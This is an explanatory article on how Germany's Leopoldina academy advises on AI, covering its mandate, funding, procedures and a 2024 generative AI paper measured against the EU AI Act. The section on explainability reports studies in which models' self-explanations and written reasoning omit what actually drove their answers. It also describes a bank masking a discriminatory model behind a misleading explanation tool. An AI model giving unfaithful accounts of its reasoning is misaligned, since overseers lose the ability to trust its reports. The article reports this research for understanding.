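# How the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, advises on artificial intelligence

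## What is the Leopoldina, and who asked it to advise politicians?

The German National Academy of Sciences Leopoldina is a learned society based in Halle, in the eastern German state of Saxony-Anhalt. It elects researchers as members for outstanding work. Since 2008 it has also had two public tasks, which it describes as representing German science abroad and advising politicians and the public. Its advice covers subjects such as artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, energy supply and reproductive medicine. The academy has no power to make or enforce rules, so any influence it has on AI policy must come from the quality of its advice and its standing as an independent body.

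Four physicians founded the society in Schweinfurt in 1652, as the Leopoldina (2025) says in its information brochure. Emperor Leopold I, after whom it is now named, recognised it in 1677 and granted it special privileges ten years later. It has been based in Halle since 1878. After German reunification it became a registered association, the usual legal form of a German club or charity, and it has kept that form as the national academy.

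On 1 July 2026 the Leopoldina had 1,741 members, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the academy's entry in the federal parliament's lobby register. More than a quarter of the members come from outside Germany. For most of its history the academy consisted mainly of natural scientists and doctors, and it opened more widely to engineering, the humanities and the social sciences only after reunification. Its subject sections still reflect this history. Ten of the 28 belong to medicine and one covers informatics, while psychology, economics and the philosophy of science fall under a smaller class for the humanities and social sciences. The academy can therefore draw on many fields that AI affects, but computer scientists are a small part of its membership.

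The Leopoldina's governing board is the Presidium, which has at most twelve members, including the president, the vice-presidents and four secretaries. It elects new members of the academy and is responsible for the content of the academy's statements. The Senate elects the Presidium by secret ballot for five-year terms. According to the Leopoldina's *Senate* page, the Senate has 40 members. Thirty represent the sections and the members in Austria and Switzerland, and up to ten may come from outside the academy. The Leopoldina's statutes reserve no seat for a government in either body.

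### The mandate of 2008

Germany had long had no national academy. The federal research ministry, then led by Annette Schavan, initiated the change. In a statement carried in PresseBox's *Leopoldina wird Nationale Akademie der Wissenschaften*, Schavan argued that politics and science needed a continuous dialogue and that Germany needed a national academy for it. On 18 February 2008 the Joint Science Conference (GWK), where the federal and state governments jointly decide on science funding and policy, decided to give the Leopoldina this role. The vote was unanimous, according to the Leopoldina (2008). The formal appointment followed on 14 July, with the Federal President as patron.

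The federal and state governments therefore asked the Leopoldina to advise politicians. The academy cites the GWK resolution as the legal basis of its role and cites no act of parliament.

Under § 2 of its statutes, the Leopoldina "contributes to the science-based consulting of the public and politics". The same paragraph leaves the missions of the German Research Foundation, the Max Planck Society and their partner organisations untouched, so the academy has no exclusive right to give scientific advice.

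No one has to take the Leopoldina's advice. Its statutes do not require the Bundestag or the federal government to consult the academy, answer its papers or follow them. They could hardly do so, since an association's statutes govern its own members and organs. The passage the academy quotes from the GWK resolution concerns how the academies are to organise their joint work, and it also places no obligation on politicians. In its self-description in AlphaGalileo's *Leopoldina* profile, the academy says it outlines options for action and leaves decisions to "democratically legitimized politicians".

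The academy therefore has to bring its papers to politicians' attention itself. It has been in the lobby register since July 2022, and declared that in 2025 it spent about €3.3 million and used the equivalent of 22 full-time staff to represent its interests to parliament and government. Its entry also lists who received individual papers. In June 2026, for example, the academy sent a seven-page paper on AI agents in medical care to members of the Bundestag and four federal ministries, none of whom had to reply.

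The Leopoldina is free to choose its topics but will also take up a question at the request of the government or another organisation, and it undertakes to handle such questions just as independently. Requests seem to be the exception. In *Policy Advice in Germany*, a web page of May 2026, the academy explains that proposals usually come from its specialist committees, its members or its own office, and that politicians ask "occasionally". It receives more proposals than it can handle. Besides the federal level, its intended readers include state governments and parliaments, associations, foundations, non-governmental organisations and interested members of the public.

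### Advising together with other academies

According to the passage the Leopoldina quotes from the governments' 2008 resolution, the new national academy was to set up a committee with acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering, and with the eight regional academies, whose umbrella body is the Union of the German Academies of Sciences and Humanities. The committee, led by the Leopoldina, would choose the topics and set up working groups, which are temporary teams of researchers that each write a paper. It would also approve the groups' recommendations after outside experts had evaluated them. The academies call it the Standing Committee or the Coordinating Committee, apparently interchangeably.

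Read literally, the resolution lets the Standing Committee decide on topics, authors and final texts. By the Leopoldina's account of its present procedure, the committee has much less say. The Presidium decides whether the academy will produce a statement, a detailed paper setting out the academy's own position, and who will write it. The outline "may be presented" to the committee. The academies choose the authors together only if partners want to take part and a joint working group forms. The governments may have had only joint advice in mind from the start, although the quoted wording contains no such limit. Either way, the Leopoldina can now publish on AI without its partners' consent, and a paper it publishes alone does not commit acatech or the Union to anything.

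Each partner sends three people to the Coordinating Committee. acatech's *Coordinating Committee of the German National Academy of Sciences* lists the Leopoldina's president, Bettina Rockenbach, as chair, along with two of her vice-presidents, two presidents and a vice-president of acatech, and the heads of three regional academies, one of whom also leads the Union. A smaller Council of Presidents prepares shared business between meetings.

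The committee still seems to be working in 2026, though there are some grounds for doubt. The Union of Academies still names Gerald Haug, Rockenbach's predecessor, as head of the Council of Presidents, but that looks like an outdated web page. The Leopoldina's general page on policy advice from May 2026 doesn't mention the committee. However, the Leopoldina's *The Coordinating Committee of the German National Academy of Sciences* gives a newer membership than acatech's list, with Siegfried Russwurm in place of Thomas Weber as one of acatech's two presidents, and reports that the Council of Presidents usually meets once a month. The lobby register also contains recommendations on dementia prevention from March 2026 that came from "the academies" in the plural, though without the partners' names.

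The full committee met once a quarter, according to both the Union and an older web page, Leopoldina's *Coordinating Committee*, but neither source is recent enough to confirm that it still does.

### Who covers AI?

The division of labour on AI dates from 2008, the year the Leopoldina was appointed. Huettl and Roebbecke recount that acatech became a national academy on 1 January 2008, because the federal government and all 16 states wanted a "voice of the engineering sciences". Germany therefore gained two national academies in just over six months, and AI falls squarely within acatech's field, engineering.

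acatech also works closer to its clients and to industry. According to acatech's *Leitlinien für die Politik- und Gesellschaftsberatung*, its guidelines of 2015, it takes up topics on its own initiative and also accepts commissions from politicians. It makes sure that expertise from business enters its projects, and it publishes the names of funders and participants with the results. The Leopoldina keeps business at more of a distance. Company representatives may speak to a working group as invited experts, but they may join one only in individual cases, when they have close links to research and the academy gives reasons for the invitation.

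acatech hosts a standing network on AI, Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems"), and the Leopoldina has no equivalent of comparable size. The federal research ministry founded the network in 2017 at acatech's suggestion, according to the platform's *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025). Nearly 200 members from research, business and civil society work in seven groups on subjects including the technical foundations of AI, robotics, mobility, health care, employment, IT security, law and ethics. They write discussion papers, guides and recommendations without pay, supported by an office in Munich and Berlin.

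The research ministry founded the network and appointed every member of the steering committee that sets its direction. The research minister, Dorothee Bär, leads the network with acatech's president, Claudia Eckert. Of the 14 committee members listed in the 2025 report, eight came from companies, including SAP, Bosch, Infineon and the translation firm DeepL. The network nevertheless calls itself an "independent broker" of expertise. Its funding is harder to establish, because the report's chapter on the network's purpose and organisation gives no budget and names no funder.

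Because of that tie, members of the steering committee could discuss the government's new AI roadmap directly with the minister when they met in Berlin on 22 June 2026. The roadmap contains 25 milestones and aims for AI to generate a tenth of German economic output by 2030. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026), members raised the effects on work, the pace of funding and the security risks of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. They also favoured further work on the network's own, separate AI roadmap. Their advice on the government's roadmap mainly concerns how to carry out a policy that the ministry has already adopted.

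No formal rule assigns AI to either academy, and their work overlaps considerably. For example, the platform has a group on health care, and the Leopoldina released its own paper on AI agents in medicine two days after the Berlin meeting. The two seem to differ more in their position as advisers than in their subjects. The Leopoldina does not share the leadership of its advisory work with a minister, and it can bring in doctors, psychologists or lawyers when needed. It is therefore better placed to ask whether a use of AI is desirable or a law is sound, while the platform is better placed to know what companies are building and what stops them from using it. The two are in regular contact because Eckert leads the platform and sits on the Standing Committee.

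### Paid by the state, independent of it?

The Leopoldina depends financially on the government. In 2025 it received about €9.78 million from the federal research ministry, which runs the government's AI roadmap, and about €2.44 million from Saxony-Anhalt, a split of 80 to 20. Donations and project grants added €1.07 million, nearly all of it from the Union, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Max Planck Society, and much of that went to historical research. Members pay no fees. The two public budgets provided more than nine-tenths of the total.

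A funder in this position could try to shape a particular paper, or the academy could become cautious in general just because its next budget depends on the funder.

The academy has several safeguards for its independence. The state funds it through an institutional grant, so ministries don't pay for individual papers. The academy picks its own topics and authors. Authors work unpaid, must declare conflicts of interest and may not represent an association or lobby group. They meet in private and keep drafts confidential until publication, and outside experts review each statement before it is published. The Presidium must approve any funding a working group seeks from elsewhere, and that money must not impair the scientific independence of the result. The Senate chooses the president, though the statutes give the responsible federal ministry a say over the employment contract if the president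 is full-time.

These are the academy's own rules, and they cannot show how people behave when a minister is displeased. They also do little to prevent general caution, which would mainly result in some papers never being written. The lobby register offers some evidence that the academy is willing to criticise policy. In June 2026 it sent parliament and several ministries a paper responding to the health ministry's draft law on health data, arguing that digital tools in health care still lacked clear incentives, binding standards and measurable targets. This was open criticism in a field close to AI, though it was aimed at a different ministry from the one that funds the academy.

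The register also records that the Leopoldina lobbied during the 2025 coalition talks for a fixed budget for research infrastructure in the new government's programme. Because its members are researchers who benefit from research funding, the academy is not neutral when it recommends more of it, on AI or any other subject, even without government pressure.

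## How does a question become a published paper?

A statement, the academy's most detailed kind of paper, goes through seven phases. *From ideas to statements* (2014), the Leopoldina's guidelines for advising politicians and the public, lists them as idea and concept, discussion and decision, detailed planning, work, external review, publication, and follow-up.

The fullest account of who decides what is an undated question-and-answer page on the Leopoldina's website. It lists 1,600 members, well below today's figure, so it is probably some years old. Its wording matches passages that critics quoted from the 2014 guidelines, so most of its rules probably date from 2014. The answers don't follow the order of the phases exactly, so placing a few of the steps takes some judgement.

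### From an idea to a working group

An idea needs no formal approval. The academy listens to its own committees and members, and also discusses topics with members of parliament, ministries, professional associations, foundations and religious organisations. The people who propose a topic then write an outline with the Science–Policy–Society Department, the academy's staff unit for policy advice. The outline names possible authors, so the proposers have an early influence on who will write the paper.

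In the second phase, committees and members discuss and develop the outline. The Presidium then decides whether to produce a statement and set up a working group.

Detailed planning mostly involves choosing the group's members. The academy looks for experts among its own members and elsewhere, in Germany and abroad, and appoints each of them individually for their expertise. The Presidium has the final say and must also approve anyone who joins later to fill a gap in the group's knowledge. Group members are unpaid, but the academy's advisory budget pays for their meetings and workshops and for any research staff. When a group starts work, the academy publishes the group's task and members' names, so outsiders can see who is writing long before the text is published.

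The partner academies share the choice of members in a joint group. The Standing Committee's own guidelines apply to such a group as well, according to the catalogue entry for the German edition, Leopoldina's *Von der Idee zur Stellungnahme* (2014).

### Drafting, review and publication

The work phase lasts about one to two years, or one to three according to a 2023 newsletter. The group meets confidentially and can also consult invited experts, hold workshops and use surveys. Staff from the department attend every meeting, and the minutes go to any partner academies.

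The group's spokespersons are responsible for guiding it to a common position. If members still disagree, the paper must state and explain their differing opinions. A statement that records no dissent should therefore mean that the group agreed, but outsiders have no minutes to check this against.

The Presidium examines the draft before any outsider reviews it. Experts from Germany and abroad, usually five to ten of them, then review it, also without pay. They must not have taken part in the group's discussions or in its consultations with invited experts. In its account of the process, the academy says in one sentence that the Presidium appoints the reviewers and in another that the president does. For a joint statement, the partners propose reviewers and agree on them together, while the Leopoldina runs the process.

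The reviewers answer a set of key questions. The president forwards their reviews to the working group, which revises the text and writes a response that should give reasons for any disagreement. The published rules don't give reviewers a veto. The academy usually publishes the reviewers' names if they consent, but the rules don't require it to publish the reviews, so readers can't see what the reviewers objected to.

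According to Wiesing, Becker and colleagues (2021) in *Wissenschaftliche (Politik-)Beratung in Zeiten von Corona*, the academy's board normally adopts the group's text before publication, which makes it an official Leopoldina paper. The academy then publishes the statement free of charge in German and English. The department handles the follow-up, which can include background talks, workshops and events in parliament.

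The Leopoldina's May 2026 description is much less detailed than the older page. It gives no phases, number of reviewers or time limit, but it doesn't withdraw the older rules. Talks with outside experts from business, politics and interest groups are now the norm, whereas under the older rules they were optional. The academy also promises to disclose uncertainties and differing scientific opinions, and to state the objectives and values behind its recommendations. It previously asked groups only to explain disagreements among their own members.

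### Which papers give the academy's own view?

The academy puts its name on several kinds of paper, but not all of them express its position.

| Type | Whose view | Who writes it | Documented review | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The academy's, and its partners' if joint | A working group | Presidium check, then usually five to ten outside reviewers | One to two years of work, sometimes three |
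| Ad hoc statement | The academy's | A group formed for an urgent question | Accelerated approval, no number of reviewers given | Seven papers between March and December 2020 |
| Discussion paper | Its named authors' | Those authors | Outside experts, no number given; the Presidium takes note of the text | No period given |
| Policy brief | Not specified | Not specified | Outside experts, no number given | No period given |

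The entries on outside review for discussion papers and policy briefs are based on one general sentence from May 2026, in which the academy says that external experts scrutinise its papers before publication. The academy doesn't specify whose view a policy brief gives, so readers have to check each brief. The academy also sets out its own positions in Future Reports, but these are about the development of science itself.

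The academy publishes both statements and discussion papers, which are easy to confuse. Its main paper on generative AI is a discussion paper, not a statement.

### Faster routes

The academy can issue an ad hoc statement on an urgent question. It issued ten during the pandemic, according to the Leopoldina's overview of its Covid-19 advice.

The Leopoldina's Presidium has since set up four standing focus groups, on biodiversity and land use, medicine, climate and energy, and digitalisation. The academy's newsletter explained that the pandemic had shown the need for faster work and a permanent advisory infrastructure (Leopoldina, 2023). Each group follows its field continuously, looks for questions on which politicians need advice and can publish at short notice, with help from other experts if necessary. The academy doesn't intend these papers to replace the slower work of working groups,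 and it gives no separate review rules for them.

AI falls under the focus group on digitalisation. The Leopoldina's *Digitalisation* page of January 2026 lists nine members besides the spokesperson, six of whom belong to the academy. Several are computer scientists, including Ulrike von Luxburg of the University of Tübingen and Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence. The others include Ralph Hertwig of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the ethicist Judith Simon, the lawyer Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and the communication researcher Annie Waldherr. The group can therefore examine an AI question from a technical, legal or behavioural angle without first recruiting anyone.

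### Rules for authors: conflicts of interest and AI-written text

The Leopoldina's *Rules for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest in the Science-Based Advice*, which the Presidium adopted on 26 May 2021, require contributors to disclose any facts that could raise doubts about their impartiality. People who propose a project submit a questionnaire with their proposal. The other authors fill one in after the Presidium approves the project, and everyone must report any such facts that arise later.

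Experts may not take part at all if the advice affects their own financial interests or those of a relative. Other ties lead to a case-by-case check. These include:

- past or present paid work for a company to which the advice could matter economically
- paid advice on the subject, within the past three years, to someone with a non-scientific interest in the result
- research funding from a donor who could want a particular outcome
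- an active role in an organisation that the conclusions could affect.

In June 2024 the academy clarified that experts must declare a seat on a company's supervisory board, but that holding one is not in principle a reason to doubt their impartiality. The list of such reasons could still apply to many of the best-qualified AI experts, because companies fund a good deal of AI research.

The department in charge of a project reads the questionnaires. If it sees a problem, a Mediation Panel assesses the case, and the Executive Board decides whether the person may take part. The procedure is looser for discussion papers. Their authors can wait to hand in the questionnaire until they submit the finished text, and if there is a problem at that point, the Presidium decides whether to publish. Failing to disclose a conflict of interest counts as a breach of good scientific practice, and the Presidium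 decides on the consequences.

All of this is confidential. The published paper must say that its authors were obliged to disclose conflicts of interest, but it need not list them, so readers have to trust that the academy judged them well.

The academy also limits its authors' use of AI. In December 2023, it issued guidelines on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (Leopoldina, 2023). The guidelines apply to everything the academy publishes, and it asks reviewers and contractors to follow them too. Authors may use a model to correct, polish or translate a text and to search it for inconsistencies. They may not use one to generate passages, figures, tables or references from a prompt, and they may not name a model as an author.

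The guidelines are less clear about uses in between. They require authors to label and document any use of a model to help create blocks of text or figures, which suggests that the ban is not complete. They don't mention literature searches or data analysis, and authors considering such uses are to ask the academy. Human authors remain responsible for the content, for copyright and for citing sources. The guidelines also warn that uploading a text can expose personal or sensitive data, a particular risk for reviewers who hold a confidential draft. They don't specify a penalty, and the Presidium is supposed to review them regularly because the technology changes quickly.

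### A case: "Digitalisierung und Demokratie"

*Digitalisation and Democracy* (2021), the English version of "Digitalisierung und Demokratie", is a joint statement by the Leopoldina, acatech and the Union of the German Academies, so its recommendations are those of all three. According to the Leopoldina's project page, *Digitization and Democracy*, the project began with a concern that digital media might distort political opinion and allow people to manipulate elections. The working group concentrated on public debate, where its members expected the greatest change.

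The group had 19 members from fields including computer science, law, sociology, philosophy and political science. Only four were members of the Leopoldina, so the academy does use its freedom to appoint outsiders. The computer scientist Johannes Buchmann led the group throughout, first with the political scientist Jeanette Hofmann and from November 2020 with Simon.

The group was already at work before November 2020, finalised the text in May 2021 and published it on 16 June. The academies give no start date, so readers cannot tell whether the group finished within two years.

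Six named reviewers, one of them from abroad, checked the draft; the rules require five to ten. One reviewer, Iryna Gurevych, worked in the same university department as Buchmann. The rules allow this, since they exclude people who took part in the work but not the authors' close colleagues.

The statement also lists the outside ties of four members. Hofmann co-directed an institute that received €1.5 million a year from Google and sat on a Facebook discussion board. Frauke Kreuter had advised Facebook on data privacy and co-directed a centre that the company helped fund. Thorsten Faas worked on a project with Facebook funding, and Andreas Breiter sat on the television council of the public broadcaster ZDF. The academies disclosed more here than the conflict rules of May 2021 require.

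Despite these ties, the paper's main recommendations would restrict Facebook and Google considerably. Its recommendation to let public broadcasters offer more online matches ZDF's interests, and its recommendation to open platform data to researchers would benefit the authors' own profession. Neither fact makes the advice wrong, but readers can take such interests into account only because the academies published them.

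The most specific advice concerns curation, meaning how platforms select and rank what each user sees. Their algorithms choose posts that keep people on the platform longer, which brings in more advertising revenue. The academies argued that companies without democratic legitimacy should not set the criteria alone. They recommended a law, preferably at European level, with several duties for the more powerful platforms:

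- to fund an independent board of government, civil society and user representatives, with binding powers over the principles of curation
- to publish those principles and information about the platform's design
- to let users have individual decisions reviewed, such as the deletion of a post.

Anyone, including people who don't use the platform, could ask the board to review the criteria.

On AI, the academies recommended more research on explainable and fair algorithms, and the use of such algorithms in practice. They call an algorithm explainable if people can understand its important decision criteria. How much explanation is needed depends on the person, since someone whose loan application has failed needs different information from an expert checking software for illegal discrimination. Fairness means that decisions respect democratic values and basic rights. The statement cites research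 that found racial discrimination in systems for detecting hate speech. It attributes such distortions to inadequate training data and proposes reference data that reflects the desired kind of fairness.

That proposal leaves open the hardest question, which is what kind of fairness the data should reflect. AI is one of three points under one of eight headings, and the main request is for research funding. The statement is much more useful to a lawmaker working on platforms than to one working on AI in general.

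The academies followed up by holding a symposium with the national academies of Israel and the United States. In the Leopoldina interview *Our report pleads for new laws* (2021), Buchmann compared the proposed boards to Germany's broadcasting councils and argued that European rules can influence American companies, as data protection law had done.

### Criticism of the Covid-19 papers

While this group was at work, the academy was also writing ad hoc statements on the pandemic, much faster. Wiesing and colleagues, ethicists and historians at the University of Tübingen, examined the first seven. They accepted that the academy had to give advice quickly but found that it often fell short of its own standards.

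The critics first objected to the choice of people. The third statement, from April 2020, dealt with psychological, legal, educational and economic questions, yet its authors included physicists, a materials scientist and theologians. The critics argued that experts who write outside their field offer only their general judgement, which makes the result "policy advice by scientists" rather than scientific advice. The academy's rules call for a wide range of disciplines, so a mixed group does not break them. But the rules also require groups to support their claims with sources, and the critics found hardly any evidence in the papers. If the critics are right, the lack of evidence clearly broke the academy's rules.

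The seventh statement raised a different problem because one of its authors, Lothar Wieler, headed the federal public health agency, which answers to the health ministry, the paper's main addressee. The academy did not publicly explain his inclusion. Its rules admit company representatives to a group only in exceptional cases and for stated reasons. The same restriction applies to people active in politics, though it is debatable whether an agency head counts as one. The conflict-of-interest rules came five months too late to apply. They would now probably trigger a check in such a case, but the check would be confidential, so the public might still get no explanation.

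The critics also objected to the choice of topics, because the papers left out triage (deciding whom to treat first when hospitals are full) and largely ignored the effects of German policy on poorer countries. These omissions are weaker evidence of rule-breaking, since the academy is free to choose its topics.

The most convincing criticism concerns the value judgements. In its seventh statement, in December 2020, the Leopoldina called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary" from a scientific point of view. Scientists can estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but they cannot determine scientifically how much freedom or schooling people should give up for that. The critics wanted conditional advice instead, such as which measures to take if the aim is to minimise deaths. They also pointed out that the Leopoldina gave no reason for its call in the third statement to keep the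 market economy.

The academy named a guiding value only afterwards, when its president, in the foreword to the collected papers, called health protection the non-negotiable goal of all pandemic measures. EASAC's *Leopoldina Ad Hoc Statements on the Coronavirus Pandemic*, a notice from the European academies' joint advisory council, repeats the principle. The critics replied that the German constitution puts human dignity first, and that dignity also gives rise to rights of freedom. The principle also fits poorly with the fifth statement, in which the academy sought to avoid school closures as far as possible and so must have weighed health against education.

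The critics also objected that the papers mostly made recommendations instead of offering options. The academy's own standard allows both. "Digitalisierung und Demokratie" also consists largely of recommendations, but it gives reasons for them, including the democratic values behind them. Recommendations can also be more practical, since a busy minister is more likely to notice a clear proposal than a list of possibilities. However, in the preface to the fourth statement, the academy had described itself, as it usually does, as a body that only outlines options.

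In January 2021, after the seventh paper, the academy published principles for its advice, stressing that scientists must explain uncertainty and the limits of knowledge. On its 2026 page, the academy goes further and promises to state objectives and values. This meets the critics' main demand, whether or not they prompted it.

According to Wiesing and colleagues, the academy saved time by letting working groups' ad hoc papers become its position without the usual formal adoption. They thought time pressure could excuse this. But in its public account of its procedure, the academy still mentions only an "accelerated approval process", without explaining who approves an urgent paper or what checks it must pass.

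## What did its 2024 paper say about generative AI and its regulation?

*Generative AI*, the Leopoldina's main paper on systems that produce new text, images or video from patterns learned in data, gives the views of three members of the academy's focus group on digitalisation: Judith Simon, an ethicist at the University of Hamburg; Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, a law professor at the University of Cologne; and Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist. The academy published it in German in October 2024 and in English that December, as number 34 in its series of discussion papers. The three reject both utopian promises and dystopian warnings and concentrate on risks that they think the public debate has neglected.

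Of the three authors, only von Luxburg is a member of the academy. The Leopoldina's press notice, *Discussion Paper on the responsible development and use of generative AI*, explains that such papers are produced outside the formal working-group process. A disclaimer at the front of the paper states that it does not give the academy's position, and does not guarantee that the three authors agree on every point. The paper names three academy staff members who coordinated it, but no reviewers. In a 2024 newsletter article, *Generative AI*, the academy attributed the criticism of European law to the authors.

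### Seven problem areas

The authors see seven problem areas, which they consider especially visible in generative AI, though not unique to it.

The paper begins with bias, arguing that systems that learn from data are conservative because they carry past conditions into the future. A system trained on data from 1950 would still decide by the standards of 1950. Developers can correct for this, but the correction is also a value judgement. Google's assistant Gemini, for instance, caused a heated dispute when it produced pictures of the American founding fathers with various skin colours and genders. According to the paper, the right answer depends on the purpose, since a historical illustration and an advertisement call for different choices. It also says that groups at risk of discrimination should take part in such decisions.

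The next two areas, explainable AI and deception, contain the paper's most detailed arguments and have their own sections below.

The 2024 paper warns that companies and governments can use what AI infers about people against them, for example to design one-sided contracts. People cannot protect themselves if they don't know what a system infers from their behaviour. Developers have also often trained models on copyrighted work without telling or paying its owners. The paper says no convincing scheme is known for paying those owners fairly or letting them decide whether their work is used.

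The 2024 paper also calls generative AI a kind of critical infrastructure. Many products now run on the same few foundation models, which are large general models that other developers build on. An error or bias in one such model can spread to all the products that use it, and users won't notice the common cause because they can't see the underlying model.

So many parties shape a finished AI system that outsiders can rarely tell who is responsible for a result. Human control also varies. A person may use AI to draft a letter but still make every decision, may step in only in exceptional cases, or may be unable to change the outcome.

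The last area is openness. Open-source models are easier to inspect, can serve small language communities and protect public authorities from a supplier suddenly restricting access. They also make it easier to mass-produce hate comments or fake news. According to the paper, the present combination of easy access and opaque commercial systems is probably the worst possible. Its example of a supplier restricting access, Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 3, was out of date by the time the English version appeared, because the company had released the code for academic use in November 2024.

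The paper makes few specific proposals, so it is more useful to lawmakers as a list of questions than as a plan. It calls for high standards of transparency and quality for foundation models, public debate about open models, and faster work on preventing harm, but it doesn't draft a rule or name an authority to enforce one.

### A refused loan

Explainable AI is the field that develops methods to show why a system produced a given output. The paper tests its promise with a hypothetical bank whose AI model turns down a loan application from a Mr Schmidt. A second program then explains that Mr Schmidt is too old and earns too little.

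A neural network combines many inputs in a long calculation, and according to the German original, Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg's *Generative KI* (2024), there is no "one true reason" to report. (The English translation is looser and could suggest that the decision has no real reason at all.) The second program therefore looks for plausible reasons afterwards. One method might change Mr Schmidt's income slightly and see what happens to the result, while another might compare him with an average customer. Each method can be technically sound, yet they often give quite different explanations of the same decision.

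This means the bank could hide discrimination by combining a model that discriminates with an explanation program that always produces unobjectionable reasons and never mentions the characteristics that decided the case. The authors argue that outsiders could not detect the manipulation even with extensive technical tests. An explanation that nobody can check has little legal value. Much of the argument rests on a 2022 study that von Luxburg co-wrote.

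The paper concludes that where an explanation is essential, developers should use simpler models that people can read directly, even if the results are somewhat worse. Its example is the decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of questions, such as whether the applicant earns more than a certain amount. This advice is practical for a bank but offers little help with generative AI, because a decision tree cannot summarise a court file. In such cases, the advice amounts to using generative AI with extreme caution or not at all. The paper accepts opaque models for routine work in which people can spot and correct mistakes quickly, such as turning notes into an email.

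### Can anyone trace why a model wrote a text?

Language models are even harder to explain. A model chooses each word based on its context, which includes the user's request and the text written so far. The paper argues that to explain an answer, you would first have to show which parts of the context the model relied on. According to the paper, no technical approach could do this in 2024, and it was difficult to imagine one. The German version makes a narrower claim, which refers to tracing the connection "from outside".

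That claim was too strong even then. In September 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues published *ContextCite*, a method that estimates which passages a model's answer depended on by removing parts of the context and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. It does not show what the model did with those passages.

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable copy of parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and mapped which internal features influenced which others. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This intervention tested the explanation, which after-the-fact methods fail to do, according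 to the Leopoldina paper. The technique gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the calculation. It also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed commercial model cannot use it.

The alternative is to ask the model to explain itself. The paper warned that such explanations sound logical but are unreliable, and this claim is better supported. The Anthropic team found a good example. Claude added two numbers by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked for its method, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this more broadly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They slipped hints into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned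 it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

The 2024 paper also calls it technically impossible to reproduce an AI application's decisions for later checks, but later work has cast doubt on this claim. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation in a language model's answers to the way servers group requests. After changing the software, it got 1,000 identical answers to the same prompt. An operator who keeps the model, settings and input can therefore repeat a decision, although a user usually can't.

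The paper's practical advice still applies despite these corrections. Researchers can now partly explain some outputs, but a court or a bank needs an explanation that holds in every case.

### Four kinds of deception

The authors consider deception a core problem of generative AI and distinguish four kinds of it:

- **about the conversation partner**, when people don't know that they are talking to a machine, which matters in customer service and far more in psychotherapy
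- **about its abilities**, when people credit a chatbot with understanding, empathy or consciousness
- **about its output**, when someone uses fake images, texts or voices to spread propaganda, defraud relatives or mislead a court
- **about where information comes from**, when a search engine or office program mixes existing sources with newly generated text.

People can continue to hold mistaken beliefs about a machine's abilities even when they know that it is a machine. The paper cites ELIZA, a simple chat program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Users readily attributed understanding to it. Labelling a chatbot may therefore stop users from mistaking it for a person without correcting their beliefs about what it can do.

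The paper's main concern is fake AI-generated content. It describes a real threat to democracy if text and images lose their value as evidence, and cites election campaigns in Slovakia, the United States and the European Union. Those cases show that fakes circulated, but not that they changed a result.

The confusion of found and generated information is the least familiar of the four and perhaps the most useful idea in the paper. Readers who follow a link to a web page can see who published it, even if the page is wrong, but a generated answer may have no such source. Readers also may not realise which of the two they are reading.

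### Does the AI Act cover these risks?

The paper asserts that the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and other laws address many of these dangers insufficiently or not at all, but it does not support this by analysing individual articles. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning those that can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The comparison below shows the Act as it stands in December 2026.

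| Problem area | Main rules in the Act | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Data-quality duties for high-risk systems; permission to use sensitive data to find bias | Which kind of fairness to aim for; the duties don't apply yet |
| Explainable AI | Right to an explanation of certain decisions | Whether the explanation matches the model's calculation |
| Deception | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; hidden marks in generated content | False beliefs about a chatbot's abilities |
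| Power | Bans on harmful manipulation and social scoring; copyright duties for model makers | Payment for people whose work trained a model |
| Critical infrastructure | Documentation and safety duties for general-purpose models | Dependence on a few models |
| Responsibility and control | Human oversight; cooperation between suppliers | Who pays for damage; most duties don't apply yet |
| Openness | Lighter duties for many open models | Continued access to closed models |

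The Act does most to address deception. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to put machine-readable marks in generated content. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or who publish AI text on matters of public interest without human review, must disclose the use of AI. Older systems had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, with lower limits for small companies.

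These rules directly address deception about whether a conversation partner is human. They also address fakes, but only when the makers obey the law, which fraudsters will not do. They help less with generated search answers, because a machine-readable mark need not be visible to the reader. The Act's only provision on false beliefs about AI's abilities is a duty for companies to support their own staff's AI literacy, and the Omnibus made clear that companies need not guarantee any particular level.

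The Act comes fairly close to the standards the paper wanted for general-purpose models, including large language models. Article 53 requires their makers to document the models, inform the developers who build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, makers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and enforcement began a year later. The paper's phrase "not at all" is therefore wrong for these models, though copyright owners receive no payment from the summary of training content.

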